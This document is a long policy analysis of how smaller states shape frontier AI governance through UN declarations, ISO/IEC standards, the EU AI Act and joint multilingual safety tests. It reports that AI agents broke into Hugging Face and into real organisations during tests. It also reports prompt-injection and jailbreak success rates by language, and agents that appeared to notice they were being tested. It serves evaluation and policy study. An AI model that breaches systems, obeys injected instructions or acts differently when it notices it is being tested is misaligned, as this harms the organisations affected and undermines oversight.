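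The Paris Call shows that countries outside the frontier can deal directly with frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, although the US government did not. Such a deal is fragile because the US government has much more power over these companies than France does, but it can start without US consent.

In a video message two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets, according to allAfrica. The Call for Control had put no such pressure on companies. The market-access condition is so far only Macron's proposal, and France can't easily impose it alone because the EU makes most of the rules for its single market.

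### The Bridgetown summit

Macron sent his message to a summit on AI safety that Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley co-hosted in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The organisers had not planned any negotiated outcome, and military uses of AI were off the agenda.

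Guterres closed the meeting by calling on UN members to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that can't do this alone. He wants governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill described it beforehand as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or regulation.

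A year is a short time at the UN. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how hard to push for the framework. The most obvious places to discuss it are the New York Dialogue in May and the Compact review in September. Guterres's list overlaps heavily with the demands in the Call for Control. The Call's 32 signatories could therefore propose it as one of the "common understandings", and would soon learn how many of the other 161 UN members agree.

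The summit also issued a *Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity*, in which the organisers urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. Sharing chips could be more practical than building a small data centre in each Caribbean state, but the pools would still need funding.

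Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building has the same difficulty: it still has no named donors. Unlike India and China in the ozone talks, Barbados has nothing to withhold until rich countries pay. The best argument for donating is self-interest, since criminals can use a poorly defended country's computers to attack targets in other countries, but no government has yet announced a sum.

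One result may be a brief on capacity-building that the UN Scientific Panel published the day before the summit. In it, the Panel's members stressed the value of testing AI systems in a country's own languages. Capacity-building wasn't among the subjects of the briefs the Panel had announced in the summer, and China had asked in February for it to be a core issue. So governments may have more influence over the Panel's agenda than its first list suggested. But the Secretary-General was about to host a summit that dealt with capacity, which could explain the choice just as well.

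### What the frontier countries organised

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the guests included UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. In the chair's statement, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for giving prominence to capacity-building and for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power". Developing countries make similar requests at the UN.

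It's less clear what members will get. Several experts at the July forum that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the organisation was mostly for show. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomatic promises. A ministry in Laos can download such a model without joining the organisation. If the organisation trains that ministry's staff to test the model, membership will have been worthwhile, but there is no public record of such training yet.

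The American alternative, Pax Silica, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined at its second summit on 25 and 26 June 2026. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there in favour of AI growth. At the time, the United States was still blocking foreign access to Fable 5. According to Tanner and colleagues, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. They joined partly because they depended on the United States, and that dependence makes it harder for them to change its rules.

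Anews reports that on 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to protect sensitive technology, reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and set up working groups on innovation policy, adoption, supply chains and security. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Of these, only Australia, Singapore and the Emirates were among the first to sign the Call for Control.

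Pax Silica also has some money, though far less than the UN fund's target of about $3 billion. The State Department plans to award three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, or at most $150 million in total, for a system that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals. Several experts at the July forum still couldn't tell what Pax Silica offered its members.

Some governments work with several groups at once. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, sent its president to Shanghai in July and signed the Call for Control in September. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador chaired the Global Dialogue. Signing several texts is easy as long as they don't conflict, and so far they hardly do. A country that belongs to two groups would have to choose between them if one adopted a testing standard that the other rejected.

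The frontier countries also hold talks with each other that exclude other countries. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American model caused an outage in Chinese ports that also stopped ships bound for Mombasa, Washington and Beijing could discuss it without telling Kenya. But an agreement between the two on reporting incidents could still improve Kenya's safety more than any text Kenya has signed.

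### What brought about the autumn declarations

The leaders who signed the Call for Control gave two reasons for acting. AI systems had recently got around test safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The Call doesn't mention either scientific assessment.

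They didn't name the incidents, but two from that summer fit well. In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published the best-known warning from an executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September, nine days before the Call.

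Timing is the best evidence that the incidents mattered. The second International AI Safety Report came out in February, the same month that 87 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't contain the word "risk". The UN Panel warned about losing control of AI agents on 1 July, and the Geneva meeting a few days later still produced no joint demand on frontier models. Twenty states made such a demand ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The comparison isn't perfect, because a group of willing countries can always agree on more than the whole UN can, but such a group could have formed in the spring and didn't.

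The frontier countries' behaviour supports the same explanation. Washington and Beijing set up their incident channel four days after the Call for Control, but they had surely prepared it before then, so they were very unlikely to be following Norway and Finland. The July incidents would help to explain why all of these countries took an interest in incident reporting in the same week.

The incidents explain less about the Paris Call. ABC Color traces it to contacts between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, almost a month before the Hugging Face attack. Tanner and colleagues report that, apart from child safety, the AI discussions there centred on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, so incident sharing was already under discussion before the attack. The summer's incidents may have made it more urgent and some companies readier to sign.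 OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused the incidents, both signed. Mistral, Cohere and Microsoft also signed, so embarrassment can't have been the only motive.

Diplomatic work best explains who signed. Norway and Finland belong to a group of eight Nordic and Baltic countries that consult each other regularly, and six of the eight were among the Call's first signatories. In Paris, all of the first six states except France had already signed the Call for Control, so Macron started with several governments that had publicly asked for independent evaluation. Gill likewise presented Bridgetown as a way to build on the momentum of both texts. Incidents affect every country at once, so they can't explain why Latvia signed in September and Brazil didn't.

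The role of the scientific assessments is the hardest to judge. One possible test is whether countries involved in the Safety Report were more likely to sign the Call. Ten of the 29 countries that nominated someone to the report's advisory panel were among the Call's first signatories (34%), compared with ten of the other 164 UN members (6%). The difference may not be due to the report, because governments that already worried about frontier AI were more likely both to nominate someone and to sign. Norway and Finland, which led the Call, had no nominee on the panel.

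The assessments may still have influenced the demands. In July, the UN Panel's members complained that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share, and the Call's signatories later asked for evaluators to have enough access. But the signatories might have got the idea from almost any paper on AI testing published in the past three years. Bengio was probably among the scientists whose warnings the leaders had in mind, and he attended the Paris meeting. Even the leaders would find it hard to separate what he says in public from what his panels publish.

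The frontier countries' own laws provide better evidence of the Safety Report's influence. Tanner and colleagues report that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, draw on both the report and an expert study commissioned by the state. Experts at the July forum also said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and affect how officials track risks. The experts spoke anonymously, and the categories are broad enough that a Chinese drafter could have arrived at them independently. The California study also covered many of the same topics as the report. Even so, lawmakers who borrow a definition rely on the report for something specific, which none of the autumn declarations does.

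The incidents probably determined when governments acted, and existing diplomatic ties determined which ones joined. The assessments seem to have given officials terms for describing risks that later became news. If so, an assessment is most useful to a small country when it is published before a crisis, because ministers won't have time to read 200 pages during one.

### How far the texts have got

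The five levels of influence give a rough measure of what countries outside the frontier had achieved through each text by late November 2026.

| Text or group | Level reached | What would show the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue | Setting the agenda | A demand from a smaller country survives in the 2027 "common understandings" |
| Call for Control | Setting the agenda | A UN text or a national law takes over one of the three demands |
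| Paris Call | Having a text adopted, by some developers | A developer lets in evaluators it would otherwise have kept out |
| Bridgetown call for a risk framework | Setting the agenda | Governments start work on a draft |
| World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica | Being present | A member other than China or the United States gets a rule changed |

The Call for Control does not deserve a higher level, even though 32 governments have adopted it, because its signatories already agreed with it and no one who resisted it has had to accept it. The Paris Call ranks higher because the companies that signed it are among those it is meant to restrain. Those companies may well have helped to write it, which would make it easier to sign and make their signatures weaker evidence of the governments' influence.

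No text has clearly reached the fifth level, and even if companies did what the texts ask, it would be hard to tell whether the texts were the reason. In September, before either the Call for Control or the Paris Call, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). If evaluators arrive at OpenAI next spring, the Paris Call will be only one of several possible reasons. A company that had made no such promise before 9 November would be a better test of whether the texts affect what companies do.

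## Technical standards and market rules: whose text was adopted

The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted governments to coordinate common standards for frontier AI. ISO and the IEC have been writing AI standards since 2018, and people from countries outside the frontier do much of the drafting. The European Union also imposes legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, nearly all of them American or Chinese, and can fine those that don't comply.

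### How an ISO/IEC standard is made

The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, SC 42, usually takes two to three years to turn a proposal into a standard:

1. Proposal: somebody fills in a form with a title, a scope, an outline and often the name of a suggested editor. According to ISO, a simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve the proposal, and at least five must name experts to work on it.
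2. Working draft: those experts write the text in a working group. An editor manages the document and a convenor chairs the meetings.
3. Committee draft: national standards bodies on the committee send comments, and the working group decides what to do with each one.
4. Enquiry draft: all of ISO's national members may vote, and many of them first ask the public for comments.
5. Final draft: if a second vote is needed, ISO (2026) sets the same threshold for it as for the enquiry draft, approval by at least 75% of the members voting.
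6. Publication: national bodies can then adopt the text as their own standard.

A single new rulebook replaced the older ones on 5 October 2026, according to a letter from ISO (2026), so some details may have changed.

In one example of the first step, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) put project 25568 to a vote from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. By September 2025, the project was on the committee's list of current projects.

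A country of eight million people that wants chatbots tested in its language has one vote at the fourth step. It can vote against the whole draft but cannot use its vote to add a clause, and by the time most countries vote, experts have settled most of the wording. The country has a much better chance of adding a clause at the second step, when the editor still has gaps to fill and may welcome a well-written paragraph.

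### Who holds the posts

The United States holds the most prominent positions on SC 42. The chair is American, and the American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, which organises ballots and keeps projects on schedule. The secretariat should be neutral and can't write the text by itself, but it knows about upcoming work before anyone else.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 27 reappointments of project editors at a meeting in Versailles in October 2024, 23 of them from countries outside the frontier. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, South Korea three, Canada and India two each, and Australia, Austria, France and Sweden one each. China and the United States had two each. Countries outside the frontier also had ten of the twelve convenors. This fits Büthe and Mattli's prediction about Germany and South Korea.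 No African or Latin American country had an editor or a convenor.

The list gives the country each editor represents but not the editor's employer. An expert on Ireland's delegation may work for an American company with an office in Dublin, so counting posts may overstate how independent the drafting is.

At the same meeting, members agreed to hold ballots on six new proposals. Three had Indian editors, and the United States objected to all three. Australia, Britain and Germany also objected to one of the three, a proposal on the quality of data that generative AI produces, but the objections failed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists that subject among the committee's new areas of work. India thus reached the second of the five levels of influence, getting a project onto the agenda against the wishes of a frontier country. The resolutions don't explain the objections,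 and it's too early to know whether any developer will use the result.

Any member can nominate a convenor. If there is more than one candidate, the one with the most votes gets the post, according to training slides from Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026). But an SC 42 convenor serves for three years, and their employer has to spare them for the whole term.

China took several decades to become influential this way. It steadily increased its participation in ISO and the IEC and is now the most active participant, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). This is encouraging for India, but much less so for a country that can't afford to attend meetings for decades.

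### Why one vote each doesn't mean equal influence

The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* reports a 2025 survey of 116 national standards bodies. The figures cover all subjects, not only AI.

| | Low-income countries | Lower-middle | Upper-middle | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC committees joined, average | 20 | 41 | 125 | 228 |
| ISO and IEC committees joined, median | 3 | 5 | 48 | 70 |
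| Delegates sent to ISO committee plenaries in 2024, average | 9 | 14 | 65 | 525 |
| Delegates sent to ISO committee plenaries in 2024, median | 1 | 3 | 5 | 58 |
| Share of delegates from companies | 20% | 16% | 23% | 57% |

The typical low-income country sent one person to ISO's committee plenaries all year, while the typical rich country sent 58. The real gap may be wider, because only 13 of the 24 low-income members answered the survey, and inactive members were probably less likely to answer. Companies provide most of the delegates from rich countries, and a company that sells the product being standardized can pay for an engineer to attend for ten years. In low-income countries, nearly half of the delegates work for the national standards body, which has many other committees to cover.

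Free entry wouldn't solve this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's core standards, has no national votes and decides by email, yet 80% of its participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on it, and the organisation estimates that they need 15 to 20 years to feel they understand its processes. If one of a ministry's three AI specialists took part regularly, this one standards body would take up about 8% of the team's working time.

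ISO pays for delegates from eligible developing countries to attend meetings on their national priorities, and about half of the 250 or so people at an SC 42 plenary join online. Adding countries may not slow the work much. The World Bank found that each additional country on a committee is associated with about three more days of drafting. If the relationship is causal, twenty more countries would add about two months to a process that takes 2.3 years on average in information technology.

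Low-income countries make up 1.4% of the average committee's members in that sector, compared with 13.1% in food and agriculture. Over a third of SC 42's members are from developing countries, but that label includes many countries far richer than Malawi.

Expertise is also scarce on the committee, which could help a small country that has some. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that SC 42's members mostly lacked deep technical expertise in AI and that safety institutes had largely not taken part. An institute can't join directly because each country has only one member body in ISO, but that body can nominate the institute's staff. Someone from Singapore or Kenya who has tested a frontier model would know things that most of the committee's members don't.

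Even an influential delegate may be working on documents that have little bearing on frontier AI, though. SC 42 deals mainly with terms, data quality, management and ordinary testing. One of its working groups' plans for future projects puts a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away, and another group gives the same timeframe for testing systems that keep learning after release. A company can release several generations of frontier models in that time.

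### ISO/IEC 42001, from draft to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI systems, is the committee's best-known text. Paul Cotton, a Canadian, convened the working group that wrote it. The enquiry draft was out by 2022, and the AI Standards Hub, a British website, urged its readers to comment before the deadline. The final draft is dated 22 September 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the standard was published that December.

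India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) approved the international text "without deviations". On 4 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, began a project to adopt it in Europe, according to the German standards body DIN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*. A Korean or Brazilian expert who got a clause into the international text could therefore see it become part of a European standard without attending a European meeting.

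In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) started work on audit guidelines under a Japanese editor and approved a handbook for small companies. A German edited a separate standard on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. The editor posts matter because auditors work from these documents when deciding whether to certify a company.

At least one frontier developer has used the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited auditor had certified that it met the standard. This is weak evidence of a change in safety practice, because Anthropic had already published its own policy on severe risks in 2023, and a certificate also helps sell software to banks. The standard doesn't limit what a model can do, so even a fairly reckless company could get a certificate.

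It is also hard to credit any part of the text to a country outside the frontier. National bodies' comments on drafts normally stay inside the committee, and a convenor shouldn't use the post to promote a national position. Many such countries were clearly present, but none can be shown to have reached the third level of influence, changing a particular clause. ISO could make this much easier to study by publishing the comments, labelled by country, once a standard is out.

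### The ITU and the trade rule

Governments have more control in the ITU, whose members are states, than in ISO. The ITU also pays for some delegates to attend, provides interpretation and organises regional groups where countries can prepare a common position. Its standards are mostly voluntary, but its radio standards become binding when governments incorporate them into the Radio Regulations, a treaty on the radio spectrum. Governments accept this because radio signals interfere across borders, so every country needs the others to follow the rules. AI has no similar treaty, and a developer can release an unsafe model without disrupting other developers' models.

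The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to base their regulations on suitable international standards. This can give a voluntary ISO standard legal weight in countries that never voted for it. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The World Bank notes that the number of poorer countries in ISO rose sharply in 1993, shortly before the agreement came into force.

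Small countries can use the rule against large ones, as Peru did over sardines. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard allowed the Peruvian species to be sold under that name with a qualifier such as the country of origin. Peru complained and won in 2002, and the EU changed its regulation. Peru's market was too small to influence the EU, but the international standard gave it a legal argument.

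The same could happen with AI if an African country exported a diagnostic device that met an ISO standard and the EU demanded something different without a good reason. It is less clear how the rule applies to a chatbot, because the agreement covers goods, and a model used over the internet may count as a service, which has different trade rules. The WTO's appeals body has had no judges since late 2020, so a country that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

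The rule could also work against a poorer country. If Kenya required stricter language tests than an international standard did, a developer's home government could challenge the requirement. Kenya would then have to argue that the standard was inappropriate for its population. The UN Panel's findings on languages might support that argument, and Kenya could use them without relying on any developer's goodwill.

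### Europe's duties for frontier developers

The EU is the strongest case of influence without frontier leadership. It has only one well-known developer of large models, Mistral, but since August 2025 its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models offered in the EU, wherever they were developed. Developers must document their models, give information to the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

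Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Bengio and twelve other independent experts, most of them European, led the drafting, and roughly a thousand participants commented. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2022 forecast of the Act's effects abroad, was a vice-chair. The developers met separately with the drafters, and civil society groups complained that this gave the companies too much say.

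The safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also send the Commission a report on each model and, with some exceptions, let outside evaluators test the model. The Paris Call's promise of independent evaluation was therefore not entirely new, at least for companies that had signed the code.

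| Developer | Position on the code in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures beyond the Act |
| The main Chinese developers | Didn't sign |

Signing is voluntary, but Meta still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order changes and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

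The EU has clearly reached the fourth level of influence, since it wrote the law and most of the leading American developers accepted the code. The companies helped shape the code, as they probably did the Paris Call, but in the EU's case a public authority can punish them for ignoring the duties behind the code.

### What developers changed

It's harder to show that European rules changed what developers do. There is some evidence for each of three possibilities:

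- A worldwide change: xAI published a finished framework for managing risks in August 2025, weeks after signing the safety chapter. The framework covers its models in general, so users outside Europe may benefit too.
- A change only in Europe: Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld the right to use its image-reading models from companies and individuals based in the EU. People elsewhere got the same models as before, and Europeans got less.
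- No visible change: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks and tested their models for several of the same risks.

This evidence is inconclusive. xAI had promised a framework at the Seoul summit and missed the deadline, so it had another reason to finish one. Meta had been cautious about releasing such models in Europe since 2024, partly because of data protection law. A leading developer in a hurry may also have kept its tests because the law now required them, and an outsider wouldn't notice that effect.

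It seems most likely that the EU has made existing practices harder to abandon, which matters a good deal because a company can quickly change its own safety policy. Under the AI Act, it would need a legal reason to skip a test for a model it sells in Europe. Since developers test a model before release, the results normally also apply to the version used in the rest of the world.

Better evidence would come from a case in which the Commission found a fault and the developer fixed it everywhere. A fix made only to the European version would show the limits of the EU's influence just as clearly. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months. California's law on frontier developers now also requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so it will be hard to attribute later changes to Europe alone.

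### Which countries copied the Act

Foreign governments have copied the Act's risk categories more readily than its duties for frontier models. Okolo and Raji compared the Act with laws and bills in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania as of mid-2025. Bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico all sort AI systems by risk, as the Act does. Chile's bill has four risk levels, from unacceptable to none, and covers systems used in Chile even if they are deployed elsewhere. These bills still have to pass, and they will then need regulators able to enforce them.

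Southeast Asian countries borrowed less from foreign rules. Their association, ASEAN, published a voluntary guide in 2024 that sets out three levels of risk and recommends more human oversight at the higher ones. The guide includes templates for companies to fill in. Taiwan's draft law uses risk categories but puts innovation first.

African governments have followed their own priorities more often. The African Union's strategy lists environmental damage and the loss of local knowledge among the main risks, which makes sense on a continent where foreign companies have left mining waste and oil spills. A Nigerian bill provides for risk assessments but doesn't set levels of risk. Okolo and Raji cite critics who think the European model fits poorly where social norms, economies and enforcement capacity differ. Brazil can probably staff a new AI regulator, but a country with three AI specialists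 would not have enough people to apply the law.

These countries have mainly copied rules for systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Such rules could protect many people, but they give a developer in California little reason to change how it tests a frontier model. The EU's frontier duties can affect a developer even if no other country copies them, but if a second large market adopted the same duties, a developer would lose more business by leaving both markets to avoid them.

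### The delays of 2026

Critics of the EU can counter, with good reason, that it gave way to American pressure. President Trump had threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

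American pressure probably contributed, but there were at least two other causes. One was that the European standards were late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for them by April 2025, and many were still unfinished a year later. Companies would have had to obey the law without the texts that explain how to comply. The delay was partly due to how JTC 21 works. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that large multinationals provide most of the experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. The committee could save time by adopting ISO/IEC texts directly, but these don't always suit the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the people affected by the organisation's products, so the committee had to write a separate standard for quality management.

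The other cause was pressure from European companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also cover the duties for general-purpose models. The EU refused to delay those duties, which began on time the following month. The Commission's powers to enforce them also began on time, a year later.

The EU postponed rules that would have burdened European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, rather than the rules for frontier developers, which fall mostly on American companies. That choice fits late standards and domestic lobbying better than American pressure. If American pressure had been the main cause, the EU should have postponed the frontier rules first. The pressure could still work more quietly, by keeping the Commission from opening investigations, and Leicht expects the EU to give in there. A fine against a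 large American developer would be good evidence that he is wrong.

The delay may do more harm outside Europe. Latin American legislators borrowed the rules that have been postponed, and their opponents can now ask why Brazil should apply a system the EU isn't ready to run.

### What Europe's rules do for smaller countries

A smaller country benefits from the EU's rules when a developer fixes a fault in the model itself. If tests for the European market show that a model helps people attack hospital networks, and the developer removes the fault from every version, a hospital in Barbados is safer too. Barbados pays nothing and risks no tariffs, and its people want much the same thing as Europeans do on the four risks in the code.

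European and Kenyan interests diverge on other subjects, such as language. The EU has 24 official languages, and neither Swahili nor Tigrinya is among them. A developer that tested its safeguards in all 24 could satisfy EU regulators and still sell a model that gives dangerous answers to Kenyans who use it in Swahili. European officials have no duty to look for that fault and aren't accountable to Kenyan voters.

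Governments outside the EU also see less of what developers disclose. Anyone can read the published summary of a model's training data, but developers send their reports on the model and on serious incidents to the Commission. If an AI agent breaks into a bank in Frankfurt, the Commission may learn how it happened while a bank in Nairobi runs the same agent without that information. The Commission could share these reports with governments outside the EU after removing trade secrets. It signed the Call for Control, which asks for this kind of sharing.

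## Joint safety tests run by several countries

A government outside the EU can test a model itself, even though it doesn't receive the safety reports that developers send to the EU. The network of AI safety institutes has published three joint testing exercises, and Singapore led or co-led all of them. The United States co-led the first, played a small part in the second and didn't take part in the third.

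### The three exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cyberattacks) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cyberattacks) |
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open |
| Languages | 14 in one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
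| Size | Three existing test sets | 699 English prompts, translated in whole or in part into nine languages | 156 tasks in each language |

The sizes in the last two columns exclude the cyberattack tests. The first exercise was a "proof-of-concept" that the institutes ran before their first meeting, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The exercise's three test sets, listed by the Korea AI Safety Institute, covered school mathematics, reading and general knowledge. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba.

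The second exercise was the first to test safeguards in many languages. The institutes presented a summary in Paris in the week of the summit there, in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The full report, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describes the method:

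1. The institutes took prompts from public test sets on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards.
2. They translated the prompts, often by machine, and had native speakers check the result.
3. Singapore ran the prompts through both models on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform.
4. A third AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and noted whether the model had refused.
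5. People at the institutes graded the answers again in their own languages. Where they disagreed with the AI grader, their verdict counted.

### Results in ten languages

On average, people found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but none by more than about 10 to 15 points. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In French, both resisted over 90% of attacks that disguised forbidden words, but only about 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. On privacy, scores were surprisingly lower in English than in other languages.

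A good score can also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, and both models sometimes produced text that had nothing to do with the prompt. The graders often had to mark such text as harmless. A later version with better Telugu but no better safeguards could therefore score worse.

Some test prompts also did not work in every country or language. A request for the full text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but in Canada the copyright had expired in 2016. In the Malay translation, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent.

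The AI grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. These averages don't show its more serious fault, which was missing unacceptable answers. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people judged 111 of the two models' 800 answers unacceptable. The grader caught only 52 of them, so a ministry relying on it alone would have missed more than half. It flagged no acceptable answers. Many of the answers it missed, in several languages, began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

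### A worked example from Japan

Japan's institute compared how the same models behaved in Japanese and English. One test used prompt injection, a type of jailbreak in which a model's input includes instructions meant to override its orders, such as an order to keep a password secret. Another test asked for private or sensitive information. The table gives the results for one model, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

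| | English | Japanese | Difference | Rough 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections that succeeded, out of 251 | 66 (26.3%) | 160 (63.7%) | 37 points | 29 to 46 points |
| Acceptable answers on private information, out of 48 | 43 (89.6%) | 44 (91.7%) | 2 points | −10 to 14 points |

In the second row, the model looks at least as safe in Japanese as in English, but this is weak reassurance for a buyer in Tokyo because the results differ by a single answer. With 48 prompts, the model could easily be ten points worse in Japanese, and the test would often miss it. The first row has five times as many prompts and a far larger gap, so chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. Against the other model, the injections succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English, which is probably a real difference but could be as small as two points.

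The ranges account only for chance in which prompts the testers used. They don't cover the choice of attacks, which matters a lot given the French results, or the fact that most tests ran only once. The grading also matters. Elsewhere in the report, people judged about half of the answers to Japanese injections acceptable for at least one model, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 63.7%. But even a rate of 50% would be nearly twice the English one.

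Korea found the same weakness. In 127 cases, an injection worked on a model in either Korean or English but not both. It worked in Korean in 98 of those cases and in English in 29. A split this uneven would be extremely unlikely if the safeguards were equally strong in both languages.

These results are of little use for judging the models on sale now, because both tested models date from 2024 and developers have released several generations since. Governments can still reuse the test method.

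### Tests of AI agents

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained an instruction to steal data. In the rest, the request was innocent but carrying it out was risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one contains a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could do no harm outside the test.

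The closed model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the open model passed between 14% and 35%. These rates are much lower than the scores for chat, but an agent could fail harmlessly, by refusing an innocent task or being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. A few agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know what they would do outside one.

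English was safer for the closed model but not for the open one, and no language was consistently the worst. With 156 tasks, a difference of less than roughly ten points between two languages could plausibly be due to chance. The finding about graders is firmer. Two AI graders disagreed with people on between 15% and 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and both graders classified the request as innocent.

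### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each institute did. The leaders ran the models and built the tools for analysis in every exercise. Kenya graded Kiswahili answers in the second exercise. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. These made up about 6% of the tasks and put risks that Kenyans face into an international test. On the five levels of influence, this counts as changing a text. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, wrote the grading guide and led the analysis, and there is no record that Kenya is allowed to repeat the test on a newer model.

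Canada is the only other member with no recorded model runs in any exercise. It could certainly have run a model of this size, so its role probably reflected a sensible division of labour. The same may be true of Kenya. Adan and colleagues are cautious here because a report can omit a smaller partner's work. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the test, which would be easy to arrange when the models are open.

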